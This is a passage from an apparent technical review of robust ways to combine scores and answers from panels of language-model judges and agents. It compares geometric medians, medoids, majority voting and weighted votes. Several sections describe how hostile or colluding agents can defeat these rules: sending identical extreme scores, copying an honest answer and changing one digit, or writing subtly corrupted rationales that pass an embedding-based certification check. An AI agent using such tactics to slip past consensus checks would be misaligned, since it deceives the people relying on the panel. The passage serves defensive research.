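Acharya and colleagues say the gap is small for zeros and inverted scores because corruption at the middle of the scale leaves the mean unchanged. But a zero is at the end of the scale, so agreement among the bad judges is a better explanation. This agreement also limits what can be concluded about attackers from the bimodal result, because if colluding judges all sent the same extreme vector, the errors in the example would be those in the row for zeros.

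HelpSteer 3 has only one criterion, so the geometric and coordinate-wise medians are identical there. The evidence for preferring the geometric median to the coordinate-wise median therefore comes from one kind of corruption on two other datasets.

### How often judges fail without an attacker

Parser failures were much rarer than most of the rates in the experiment. The worst judge failed on 2.4% of responses in HelpSteer 2, and every judge had a 0.0% failure rate on UltraFeedback. The mean rate of 0.59% on HelpSteer 2 lowers an average on a 0–4 scale by at most 0.02 points, so ordinary parser failures give little reason to replace averaging on these two collections.

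The rates on HelpSteer 3 were higher, but the 33% that Acharya and colleagues report for Gemma-4B conflicts with their other figures. They publish rates for 13 judges, including Gemma-4B, and none is above 16%. Those rates add up to 44%, which divided by 13 gives the reported mean of 3.38%. The 33% must therefore belong to one of three Claude 4.5 models that judged only HelpSteer 3, so small models are not the only ones that fail often. With 100 samples, each percentage point is a single reply.

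A program can also retry when it cannot read a judge's reply. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) describes a five-judge panel that uses the median score on each criterion. Its program would have recorded zeros for any reply still unreadable after several retries, but this never happened in the reported runs.

The same paper overstates what the median does by claiming that, with two unreliable judges out of five, the result equals the median of the other three. This is true if one unreliable score is above the reliable ones and the other is below. But if the reliable judges give 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and both unreliable judges give 1, the median is 0.3 instead of 0.2.

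The choice of rule can change results even when nobody attacks the panel. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, uses the median of three judges' scores. Its developers compared the median with the average on 168,383 sets of three scores. On the two parts that need the most professional judgement, averaging would have moved more than half of the scores by over 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judges there decide whether an answer meets each requirement, so two might give 1 and the third 0. The median is then 1, while the average is 0.67, a score that no judge gave. The comparison does not show which rule is more accurate.

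### How many independent judges a panel is worth

Averaging reduces random error less when the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose that every judge's errors have variance σ² and that every pair of judges has an error correlation of g. The variance of the average of n judges is then

σ²·(1 + (n − 1)·g)/n.

This is the variance that n/(1 + (n − 1)·g) independent judges would produce. That number of judges is called the effective panel size, and it never exceeds 1/g, however many judges are on the actual panel.

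Acharya and colleagues found that judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.49 on both HelpSteer collections and 0.71 on UltraFeedback. At these correlations, three judges are equivalent to 1.5 independent judges on HelpSteer and 1.2 on UltraFeedback, and all 13 would be equivalent to only 1.9 and 1.4. In the experiments, the error fell sharply between one judge and three, and a fourth made little difference.

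However, these are correlations between raw scores, and the formula uses correlations between errors. Two perfect judges would have a score correlation of 1, because both would follow the truth, but they would share no errors. The raw figures can therefore make a panel look less independent than it is. Acharya and colleagues also measured whether judges tend to be close to the reference score on the same responses, which is closer to measuring correlation between errors. Those correlations were 0.45 to 0.53, so three judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones. Part of the correlation may come from mistakes in the reference scores, which make all the judges look wrong at once.

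Two other papers measured correlations between errors directly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.391 among nine judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports 0.206 for ten judges on 1,133 pairs of responses, and finds that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors.

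| Panel | Judges | Correlation | Effective size | Limit (1/g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acharya and colleagues, HelpSteer 2 | 13 | 0.49 (scores) | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Acharya and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 13 | 0.71 (scores) | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.391 (errors) | 2.18 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.206 (errors) | 3.51 | 4.9 |

Correlation also weakens RoPoLL's guarantee. For correlated judges, the upper bound on the error holds with probability at least 1 − 1/(b² × effective size). Since b is below one half and the effective size of three judges is about 1.5, this number is always negative for a panel of three, so it guarantees nothing. The paper calls the probability "non-trivial" in its main text but acknowledges in an appendix that it is uninformative for panels of three.

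Acharya and colleagues use the effective size to justify panels of three. With a correlation of 0.49, going from three judges to nine reduces the random error of the average by only about 9%. But the effective size leaves out another benefit of a larger panel, which is that most of its members are less likely to fail at once. If failures are independent, the chance that more than half of the panel fails is:

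| Failure rate per judge | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 2.0% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 9.9% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |

A developer who worries about occasional failures may want more than three judges, even if the extra ones hardly improve accuracy on ordinary answers. The extra judges help less when the same prompt makes several of them fail.

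### Medians in the Proof of Quality simulation

In January 2026, Tian and colleagues published a simulation of the open network in which evaluators' scores determine payments. The researchers all work for DGrid AI, the company behind the Proof of Quality payment mechanism, so the test was not independent. Each evaluator gives a single number, so the results are relevant to the ordinary median but provide no evidence for using the geometric median on score vectors.

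Five small language models produced 2,000 outputs, half of them answers to questions and half summaries of news articles. The five evaluators were small models that measured how similar each output was to a reference answer, which a working network would not have for new questions. The measure of true quality also used the reference answer, counting the words it shared with the output.

Without any attack, the combined scores had these correlations with that measure:

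| Rule | All outputs | Questions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.581 | 0.742 | 0.514 |
| Median | 0.748 | 0.865 | 0.542 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.725 | 0.844 | 0.545 |

One evaluator probably accounts for much of the difference. Its scores had a correlation of −0.487 with quality, so it tended to give worse outputs higher scores. The other four had correlations between 0.392 and 0.754. The median limited the faulty evaluator's effect without anyone having to identify it. The best single evaluator, at 0.754, still did slightly better than any of the combined scores. An operator with some labelled examples could have found the faulty evaluator and removed it.

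For the attacks, the simulation drew three of the five evaluators at random for each output. Tian and colleagues tabulate the effect on the average payment to the models' operators when 80% of the evaluators are hostile:

| Attack | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | −1.1% | −0.5% |
| Occasional large changes | −2.2% | −0.8% |
| Lowering every score | −52.1% | −57.2% |
| Raising every score | +39.3% | +44.9% |

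With only three scores, the trimmed mean is the same as the median.

The median does worse than the mean when the hostile evaluators all push scores in the same direction. If four of the five evaluators are hostile, any three drawn include at least two hostile ones, so honest evaluators are never a majority. The mean still gives an honest evaluator a third of the weight when one is drawn. When the hostile scores are random noise, the median does better even with four hostile evaluators, because their errors go in different directions. The same pattern appears in the simplified three-judge example, where the geometric median does better than the average when the bad scores are scattered and worse when they are identical.

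Tian and colleagues also tried a weighted mean that gives less weight to evaluators whose scores often differ from the combined score. It did almost exactly as well as the plain mean under all four attacks. An evaluator's weight falls only when its score is more than 5 points from the combined score on the 10-point scale, and without an attack the average distance was between 0.9 and 2.1 points. Most weights could therefore rise to the permitted maximum, which left the evaluators with nearly equal weights. The combined score also depends on the hostile evaluators, so when they are in the majority, agreement with it does not show that an evaluator is honest.

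## Choosing a free-text answer by its distance to the others

Score vectors require evaluators, but a system without evaluators can compare the workers' answers directly. When the answers are explanations, summaries or programs, two workers rarely write the same words, so the system can't pick a winner by counting identical answers. It can instead measure how far apart the texts are and choose one that is close to the rest.

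### Turning texts into distances

An embedding model converts a text into a vector, called an embedding, which often has several hundred numbers. Developers train the model to give nearby vectors to texts with similar meanings. Most systems scale every embedding to length 1, so the straight-line distance between two embeddings ranges from 0 if they point in the same direction to 2 if they point in opposite directions. A system can also compare two texts without embeddings, for example by counting the word sequences they share.

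Weiszfeld's method works on embeddings as it does on score vectors, but the geometric median it finds is a point with no text attached. The system therefore has to return one of the actual answers. It can choose the answer nearest the geometric median, or it can choose the medoid, which requires only the distances between pairs:

- Measure the distance between every pair of answers.
- Add up each answer's distances to all the others.
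- Return the answer with the smallest total, and settle ties by a fixed rule.

Suppose four honest workers send answers A to D and a hostile worker sends E.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| E | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0 | 4.4 |

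The medoid is B.

*A Sub-Quadratic Exact Medoid Algorithm* (2016) points out that the answer nearest the geometric median may not be the one with the smallest total distance to the others. Suppose two answers are at (0, 1), two at (0, −1), one at (0.8, 0) and one at (−0.8, 0). The geometric median is (0, 0), and the nearest answers are the two without duplicates. Each of these has a total distance of 6.72 to the other answers, while each of the remaining four has a total of only 6.56 because its duplicate is at distance zero.

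### How far away a winning hostile answer can be

The medoid's total distance to the n answers is at most 2(1 − 1/n) times the geometric median's. Let z be the geometric median and S its total distance to the answers. The distance between two answers is at most the sum of their distances to z. If we apply this bound to every pair and add up all the answers' totals, each answer's distance to z is counted 2(n − 1) times. The n totals therefore add up to at most 2(n − 1)·S, and their average is at most 2(1 − 1/n)·S. The medoid has the smallest total, which cannot exceed the average.

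For nine answers the factor is 1.78. If all nine are equally far apart, the actual ratio is 1.33.

A second bound limits where a hostile medoid can be. Suppose n − f honest answers lie within r of a centre, and a hostile answer y lies at a distance D from it. The distances from y to the honest answers add up to at least (n − f)(D − r). Now take any honest answer x. It is within 2r of every other honest answer, so its distances to them add up to at most 2r(n − f). It is also within D + r of y, so it can be at most D + r further than y is from each of the f hostile answers, including y itself. For y to have the smallest total,

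(n − f)(D − r) ≤ 2r(n − f) + f(D + r), so D ≤ r(3n − 2f)/(n − 2f).

With nine answers, two of them hostile, y must be within 4.6r of the centre. Choosing x as the honest answer nearest to y tightens this limit. If d is the distance between x and y, the condition becomes (n − f)d ≤ 2r(n − f) + fd. Since D is at most d + r, this gives D ≤ r(3n − 4f)/(n − 2f), which is 3.8r in this example.

Returning the answer nearest the geometric median gives a slightly better guarantee. By Minsker's bound, the median is within 1.04r of the centre, so some honest answer is within 2.04r of the median. The chosen answer is at least as close to the median, so it is within 3.1r of the centre.

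These are upper limits, but a hostile medoid can be at least 1.83r from the centre, well beyond the geometric median's limit of 1.04r. This can happen when seven honest answers are 1.28r from one another and two colluders send the same text, 1.54r from each honest answer. Each of the nine answers then has a total distance of 10.75r to the others, so the hostile text ties for first place.

The proofs require a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. The popular "cosine distance", 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, violates this inequality. For vectors of length 1, it is half the squared straight-line distance, so a medoid computed with it is the answer nearest the mean. Two colluders can therefore exploit it by shifting the mean, as in Blanchard and colleagues' attack on squared distances.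 Scaling the embeddings to length 1 limits the damage, because f hostile answers out of n can then shift the mean by at most 2f/n.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding and its successors

Researchers in machine translation and speech recognition used a similar rule, minimum Bayes risk decoding, long before panels of agents existed. It samples many outputs from one model and selects the one with the smallest expected loss, where the loss measures how much an output differs from the others the model might produce. *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) traces the method to 2002 and 2004 papers by Kumar and Byrne. If the loss is a distance and the samples stand in for the model's whole distribution, the selected output is the medoid. If the loss is 0 for identical answers and 1 otherwise, the rule becomes majority voting, as *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk*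 (2025) explains.

The method relies on correct answers resembling one another and wrong answers differing from one another. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this pattern with plots of 30 sampled answers to each of four questions. Several experiments in 2026 tested selection rules that depend on this pattern, but none included hostile agents.

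Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, grouped a model's samples by their embeddings and returned the sample nearest the mean of the largest group. This gained up to 17 points on mathematics problems and up to 4 on programming tasks compared with choosing a sample at random. On news summaries it gained about one point of Rouge-1, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. Samples near the centre were also more accurate than those at the edge.

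*Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) embedded only each sample's final answer and chose the answer whose embedding was nearest the mean. In one physics example, six of ten samples gave the correct result, each written differently. Exact matching counted ten different answers, while the embedding rule chose the correct one. Embedding the whole chain of reasoning lowered accuracy, because shared phrases made all the samples look alike.

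They also tested a medoid, but defined it with squared distances, so it should pick the same answer as the rule based on the unweighted mean. But for one model, Qwen2.5-3B, they report average accuracies of 55.6% for the medoid and 57.0% for the mean rule. Unless ties explain the gap, their program did not follow the published formula. In debates between copies of a model, the mean rule did about as well as majority voting with 10 copies and one to two points better with 20.

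Choosing the medoid improves quality only slightly when the samples barely differ. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (Ahmed and Elafifi, 2026) drew up to 64 samples from models with two to three billion parameters and returned the medoid of the largest group, using summed cosine similarity. On open-ended prompts this raised quality by at most 0.30 points on a 10-point scale, because almost all the samples had the same meaning. Raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, lowered quality by a net 0.64 points. A panel of different models might give more varied answers, but the experiment did not include one.

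*ModeX* (2026) likewise groups one model's samples and returns a central one, but it compares them by shared word sequences. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) groups answers with similar embeddings, chooses a group by majority vote, and asks a model to pick the best answer in that group. Its error analysis uses the binomial distribution, which assumes independent errors, so it does not cover collusion.

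### Similar wording, different answer

The main weakness of all these rules is that embeddings mostly capture topic and wording. In the example above, suppose the hostile worker copies B and changes one digit. The new E might be 0.05 from B, 0.38 from A, 0.29 from C and 0.48 from D. Its total distance would be 1.20, compared with 1.25 for B, so the system would return the wrong number. Both distance bounds would still hold, because E is as close to the centre as an honest answer.

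Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, measured how well embeddings preserve numbers. They wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gave an investor a 20% stake and the other 5%. Across 13 embedding models and 18 number formats, the correct answer was closer to the question only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With four-digit whole numbers, the result was no better than guessing. The test compares answers with a question, not with each other, but it shows that embeddings preserve little of a number's meaning.

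*Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that, for 19 of 24 models, the similarity between the embeddings of two numbers followed their spelling more closely than their value. *The Six Sigma Agent* relies on "$5M" and "$5,000,000" having similar embeddings, but a system that groups those two may also group "$5M" with "$6M". Extracting the number and comparing it exactly is safer for answers that depend on one.

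Even with perfect embeddings, the most typical answer can be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can miss a correct answer that few samples support and favour a tight group of answers that share the same mistake.

### Geometric medians in agreement protocols

Two recent protocols use the geometric median to reach agreement despite hostile participants. *Proximal Byzantine Agreement* (Shadmon and Arden, 2025) presents one designed for noisy measurements such as sensor readings. The receiver computes the geometric median of every subset of a chosen size and returns the median that best matches its own subset. It also computes a ball around the result guaranteed to contain the honest values' geometric median. The ball's radius depends on the spread of the received values after discarding the f furthest from their median, so the receiver does not need to know the honest spread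 in advance.

When messages can be delayed indefinitely, the protocol needs 4f + 1 participants to tolerate f hostile ones. With nine participants, two of them hostile, it can decide after seven values arrive, by comparing 21 subsets of five. An older protocol, Byzantine Vector Consensus, needs (d + 2)f + 1 participants for vectors of d numbers. For embeddings of 768 numbers, it would need 771 participants to tolerate one hostile participant. Shadmon and Arden simulated hostile participants, but only on numeric vectors with up to 18 dimensions. A system that used the protocol for text would still have to find an actual answer near the result.

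In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) tested a protocol with ten language-model agents, two of them hostile. The agents judged 50 claims about climate from supplied evidence, and each sent a verdict (support, refute or insufficient evidence) and a written rationale. The protocol takes the largest verdict group and looks within it for at least five agents whose embeddings are close together. It computes the geometric median of those embeddings, rounds it and has the agents sign a hash of the result. The signed hash records both the verdict and the reasoning behind it, but the protocol never turns the median back into text. If it finds no such group, it certifies only the verdict, or nothing if the vote is tied.

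The first attacks mostly promoted a different verdict, which put the hostile agents outside the group that the embedding check examines. Xu and colleagues withdrew their earlier claim of safety and wrote new attacks that kept the honest verdict but corrupted the reasoning. In a pilot with ten claims, every rationale that subtly widened or narrowed the conclusion passed the check, as did 70–80% of those that substituted unsupported reasoning.

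The check failed because honest rationales differed more from one another than from the corrupted ones. One honest rationale in ten was more than 0.99 radians from the honest geometric median, while typical attacks were 0.58 to 0.85 radians from it. An angle of 0.99 radians corresponds to a straight-line distance of about 0.95. With r = 0.95, n = 10 and f = 2, even the tighter medoid bound is 3.5, which excludes nothing because no two embeddings can be more than 2 apart.

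A simple count of shared words detected the attacks much better than the embedding distance did. It scored a random attack as more suspicious than a random honest rationale 87–98% of the time, compared with 62–74% for the embedding distance. An attacker could probably evade it by copying the honest agents' vocabulary but reversing the meaning, though Xu and colleagues did not test this.

Restricting the answers' format helped more. In a pilot with eight claims, replacing free-text rationales with answers of at most six words cut the typical distance for honest answers from 0.43 to 0.02 radians, while the typical distance for attacks stayed at about 0.7. The honest answers were then nearly identical strings, so the system could compare them without embeddings.

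Close agreement between rationales did not indicate a correct verdict either. The size of the verdict's lead over its rival predicted whether it matched the honest agents' choice, but the tightness of the embedding group predicted this worse than chance. The stricter form of the check requires seven of the ten agents to be in the group, which guarantees that most honest agents support the verdict. But if seven agents give the same verdict, it is already at least four votes ahead of any other, a larger lead than two hostile agents could create. Counting the votes would therefore certify every verdict that the embedding check can certify with that guarantee.

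## Comparison with majority voting

In Xu and colleagues' protocol, counting the agents' verdicts worked at least as well as checking the geometry of their rationales. When agents send only votes, the geometric median and majority voting always choose the same option.

### Plain votes as vectors

With K options, a vote for option k can be written as a vector of K numbers, with a 1 in position k and 0 everywhere else. If there are three options, a vote for the second is (0, 1, 0). The squared distance from a point z to a vote for option k is

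|z|² − 2z_k + 1,

where z_k is the k-th coordinate of z. The larger z_k is, the closer z is to the votes for option k.

If option A has more votes than option B, the geometric median z has at least as large a coordinate for A as for B. Suppose A's coordinate were smaller. Swapping the two coordinates would leave the length of z and its distances to votes for all other options unchanged. The distances to each A vote and each B vote would trade places, so the larger group would have the shorter distance and the total distance would fall. This is impossible because z already has the smallest total.

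The coordinates of A and B can be equal only if z coincides with the votes for some third option. Otherwise, a small step that raises A's coordinate and lowers B's by the same amount would reduce the total distance. If the median does lie at a third option's votes, that option has the largest coordinate, so by the swapping argument no option has more votes. The outright leader therefore always has the highest coordinate, and only losing options can tie despite unequal counts. Chen and colleagues describe the geometric median as a centre "based on majority vote", which is literally true for plain votes.

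The geometric median can equal the leading option's vector even if that option has less than half of the votes. Suppose 11 agents split 5, 2, 2 and 2 over four options. The unit vectors from (1, 0, 0, 0) to the six other votes add up to (−4.24, 1.41, 1.41, 1.41), which has length √24 = 4.90. This is less than 5, the number of votes at (1, 0, 0, 0), so that vector is the geometric median. The unit vectors cancel more when the other votes are spread over more options, and with very many options, a leading option with just over 41% of the votes can be the median.

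The coordinates of the geometric median are a poor measure of support for each option. When three options receive 4, 3 and 2 votes, the vote shares are 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22, but the geometric median is (0.74, 0.16, 0.10). A developer who read 0.74 as the panel's confidence in the first option would overestimate that confidence.

The mean of the vote vectors is the list of vote shares, so it also picks the leader. The medoid does too, because any two different votes are equally far apart. The coordinate-wise median, however, returns only zeros when every option has less than half of the votes, as with the three budget votes earlier. None of these rules improves on counting when the inputs are plain votes.

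### How many hostile voters a majority vote tolerates

Let a be the hostile share of the agents. Among the honest agents, a share p gives the right answer and a share q gives the most popular wrong one. The most damaging attackers all back that wrong answer. The right answer then has (1 − a)p of the votes and the wrong one has (1 − a)q + a, so the right answer wins if

(1 − a)(p − q) > a, or a < (p − q)/(1 + p − q).

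For p = 0.7 and q = 0.1, the limit is 0.6/1.6 = 37.5%. For p = 0.5 and q = 0.3, it is 0.2/1.2 = 16.7%. The limit reaches one half only if every honest agent is right.

This is the condition for averaging bounded scores, a < g/(100 + g), with a scale of width 1 instead of 100. Each vote is a score of 0 or 1, and the honest margin g is p − q. The geometric median's breakdown point of one half does not raise the limit, because on plain votes the geometric median gives the same winner as majority voting.

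*An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) cites earlier findings that majority voting becomes much less effective once at least half of the agents are adversarial. By the formula, coordinated attackers can win with well under half the votes if the honest agents are divided. Attackers who split their votes evenly among all the options do much less damage, because they don't change the leading answer's margin among the honest agents.

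On a small panel, p and q also vary by chance from one question to the next. Suppose seven honest agents answer independently, each with a 70% chance of being right and a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer that two hostile agents support. The hostile share is 22%, well below the limit of 37.5%. Even so, the right answer gets more votes than the hostile one on only 83% of questions, compared with 97% without the hostile agents. The two answers tie on another 9%.

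### What graded scores add

A vote reveals only an agent's favourite answer. Scores also show how good the agent thinks the other answers are, which can matter when several answers are good.

No published experiment appears to compare robust aggregation of scores with majority voting by the same agents. Jo's accuracy test does not make this comparison, because its baselines represent votes on a single leader's proposal. Jo's published score table allows a rough comparison on one question. If each evaluator votes for the answer it scored highest, splitting its vote equally between ties, the eight honest evaluators give 3.03 votes to the winning answer w7, 1.53 to w8, 1.03 to w6, 1 to w2, and the rest to three other answers. Each hostile evaluator gives one vote to w9.

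| Rule applied to Jo's table | Hostile evaluators withstood |
|---|---|
| Each evaluator votes for its favourite answer | 3 |
| Average of totals | 5 |
| Geometric median (Jo's test) | 6 |
| Median of totals | 7 |

Voting fails first because the honest evaluators all thought w7 was fairly good but did not all rank it top. Most of their other votes went to answers that were also correct. If the system pools votes by letter, the correct letter has 5.97 votes. That letter then still wins against five hostile evaluators if no other answer chose w9's letter, or against three if all the incorrect answers did.

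Voting can also be more robust than averaging scores. Suppose every honest evaluator gives the right answer 80 points out of 100 and its rival 70. If the panel votes, the honest evaluators all choose the right answer, and no hostile minority can outvote them. If the system averages their scores, hostile evaluators making up just over 9% of the panel can reverse the order by giving the right answer 0 and its rival 100, because this gap is ten times the honest evaluators' gap. The median of totals also withstands any hostile minority in this case. Converting scores to votes therefore protects against exaggeration when evaluators agree on the order, but it discards useful information when they agree on quality and differ over the favourite.

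### Probabilities

Agents can also report a probability for each option. With two options and an odd number of agents, an option's median probability exceeds one half exactly when most agents favour it. Taking the median then selects the same option as a majority vote, but also gives a probability.

With three options the results can differ. Suppose seven agents send these probabilities for A, B and C:

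- three send (1, 0, 0)
- two send (0, 0.6, 0.4)
- two send (0, 0.45, 0.55)

Majority voting chooses A, which gets three of the seven votes, while the other two answers get two each. The average, (0.43, 0.30, 0.27), also favours A. The geometric median is about (0.10, 0.47, 0.43) and favours B, because the other four agents agree closely that A is wrong.

If the three agents who chose A are colluding, the geometric median stops an attack that defeats both of the other rules, but if they are honest specialists, it discards the correct answer, which only they knew. Colluders could also adapt by sending (0, 0, 1). All the vectors would then lie on one line, the median would be (0, 0.45, 0.55), and C would win. The geometric median here prevents colluders from imposing A, which the honest agents had ruled out, but still lets them decide between B and C.

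### Numeric answers

For numerical answers, the equivalent of majority voting is returning the most frequent value. This works poorly for estimates, because honest agents seldom give exactly the same number. Suppose five honest agents estimate a weight as 68, 70, 71, 73 and 74 kg, and two colluders both say 95 kg. The most frequent value is 95 kg, while the median is 73 kg. In the voting formula, p is only 0.2 because no two honest agents agree.

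Choosing the most frequent answer is better than taking the median when only an exactly right answer is useful. If three agents correctly answer 12 and four others answer 40, 41, 43 and 50, the vote returns 12 and the median returns 40. The vote is correct whenever more agents agree on the right answer than on any one wrong answer, while the median is correct only if a majority of agents are right or the errors fall on both sides of the truth. With an even number of agents, the usual median may also be a value no agent gave, such as 15 when the middle two answers are 12 and 18.

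*Wisdom of the Machines* (Talebirad, Parsaee et al., 2026) tested medians on estimates from photographs. Three vision models (GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama-3.2-11B) estimated people's weights, the weights of small objects and the prices of Amazon products, with 100 images for each task. The median of the three models' answers at temperature 0 was closer to the truth than 68% of single guesses on average. The share ranged from 65% to 71%, depending on the task and whether the prompt included extra information, such as the person's height.

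Part of this advantage is guaranteed, because the middle of three guesses is always at least as close to the truth as one of the other two. In the price task, each model guessed only once, so the median could not do worse than second out of three. The estimates could also be poor in absolute terms. For prices, the median's mean relative error was 88% when the models saw only the image and 45% when they also saw the product's title.

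The median ranked significantly better than the mean in every comparison that Talebirad and colleagues could test. They attribute this to outliers, which arose even though the experiment had no hostile agents. They did not test the most frequent value. For the two weight tasks, sampling each model repeatedly at higher temperatures gave no significant improvement over taking one answer from each model. Different models can err in opposite directions. For one photograph, Llama overestimated a person's weight and the other two models underestimated it.

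### Where voting has the advantage

Majority voting needs no evaluators, so it avoids errors such as their high scores for the incorrect answer w8 in Jo's test.

Voting also suits answers that a program can easily check for equality, such as multiple-choice letters, whole numbers or the output of a piece of code. The program may have to recognize that 0.5 and 1/2 are the same, but it does not need an embedding model, and attackers have no scale to exploit.

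Majority voting cannot choose the correct answer when more agents support a wrong one, but an evaluator that reads the agents' reasoning can. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents such an evaluator, AgentAuditor. It splits each agent's reasoning into steps and merges similar steps into a tree. Wherever the tree branches, a model reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch, then chooses the branch whose reasoning is best supported. Yang and colleagues trained this model on examples in which the number of agents on a branch was not a reliable guide to whether the branch was correct.

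A separate test of AgentAuditor used only questions that most agents got wrong and at least one got right. Majority voting scores 0% on these by definition. AgentAuditor chose the correct answer for 65.35% of those from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 81.82% of those from AMC, a set of competition problems. The AMC figure may rest on few cases, since 9 correct answers out of 11 would give 81.82%.

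Such questions are only a fraction of the total. AgentAuditor was on average about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than majority voting across four ways of organizing the agents and four benchmarks. An ordinary model judge had a lower average accuracy than majority voting in three of the four cases (for example, 55.65% against 56.73%).

These experiments concern shared mistakes among small models, not attacks. AgentAuditor also relies on a single judging model, so a hostile judge could overrule a correct majority. A panel of judges whose scores are combined by a robust aggregator would limit that risk, but Yang and colleagues did not test one.

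### Optimal Weight

A vote can also use more information without asking for scores. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, ICML 2026) proposes two rules that do this.

Optimal Weight gives each agent's vote a weight that depends on the agent's accuracy x. With K options, the weight is

w = ln((K − 1)·x/(1 − x)).

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. If the system shuffles the options so that errors are not concentrated in one position, an agent chooses the correct option with probability x and any particular wrong one with probability (1 − x)/(K − 1). A vote for an option therefore multiplies its odds against any other option by the ratio of these two probabilities, and taking logarithms turns the product of the ratios into a sum. An agent that guesses at random has weight 0. With two options, an agent that is right 90% of the time has weight 2.20 and one that is right 60% of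 the time has weight 0.41, so one strong agent outvotes five weak ones.

If the agents err independently, no rule that uses only their votes and accuracies is right more often than majority voting with the best weights for those accuracies. When all the agents are equally accurate and better than guessing, these weights are equal, so unweighted majority voting is optimal.

The accuracies are usually unknown, so Ai and colleagues estimate them without an answer key. One method finds the accuracies that best fit how often each pair of agents agrees. With two answer options, let b_i = 2x_i − 1, where x_i is agent i's accuracy. If agents i and j agree on a share s of questions, then 2s − 1 equals b_i·b_j. Suppose agents 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so b₁² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64. This gives agent 1 an accuracy of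 90%, and the same calculation gives 80% for agent 2 and 70% for agent 3.

Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates. The agreement rates alone can't rule these accuracies out, so Ai and colleagues assume that no agent is worse than guessing.

### Inverse Surprising Popularity

The other rule, Inverse Surprising Popularity, does not require knowing how accurate each agent is. It adapts a rule for human crowds that chooses the answer with more votes than expected from the crowd's own answers. The inverse rule takes each option's vote count and subtracts the number of votes expected if the other agents had answered differently.

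With two options, if each agent chooses each option half of the time, the rule reduces to a weighted vote in which an agent's weight is its average rate of agreement with the others. The original rule instead gives more weight to agents that disagree with the others, which explains why it did worse than majority voting in Ai and colleagues' simulations.

In one simulation, four agents with accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% answered 10,000 two-option questions. Majority voting with random tie-breaking was right on 85.13% and Inverse Surprising Popularity on 90.48%. The whole gain comes from 2–2 ties, which should occur on about 21% of such questions. If every pair of agents agrees at least half the time, Inverse Surprising Popularity differs from majority voting only on ties, because one agent cannot outweigh three. Dropping the weakest agent and taking a majority vote of the other three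 would give the same expected accuracy as Inverse Surprising Popularity, 90.2%.

Ai and colleagues then formed panels of four models, one from each of four families, using eight real models in total. The panels chose the better of two responses (UltraFeedback), answered four-option exam questions (MMLU), and predicted whether women in India would listen to a maternal-health message (ARMMAN). The strongest panel's results were as follows.

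| Dataset | Questions | Majority voting | Inverse Surprising Popularity | Optimal Weight | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 56,380 | 72.21% | 73.26% | 73.66% | 73.14% |
| MMLU | 109,820 | 89.32% | 90.01% | 90.37% | 91.02% |
| ARMMAN | 11,785 | 85.24% | 85.78% | 85.78% | 85.32% |

The gains over majority voting are statistically significant but small, between 0.5 and 1.5 points. On MMLU, the best single model beat every aggregation rule, although identifying that model requires an answer key.

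Weaker panels gained more. The largest improvement was 14.2 points, from 70.10% to 84.30%, on ARMMAN, for a panel that combined Phi-4 with three weak models. Optimal Weight also scored exactly 84.30% in the three other panels that contained both Phi-4 and GPT-3.5, probably because it gave one model enough weight to determine the answer by itself.

Ai and colleagues also tested 13,886 MMLU questions on which at least two of the four strong models gave the same wrong answer. Majority voting can be right on these questions only when it breaks a 2–2 tie correctly. It scored 17.23%, compared with 18.66% for Inverse Surprising Popularity and 24.79% for Optimal Weight.

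### Weighted votes against hostile agents

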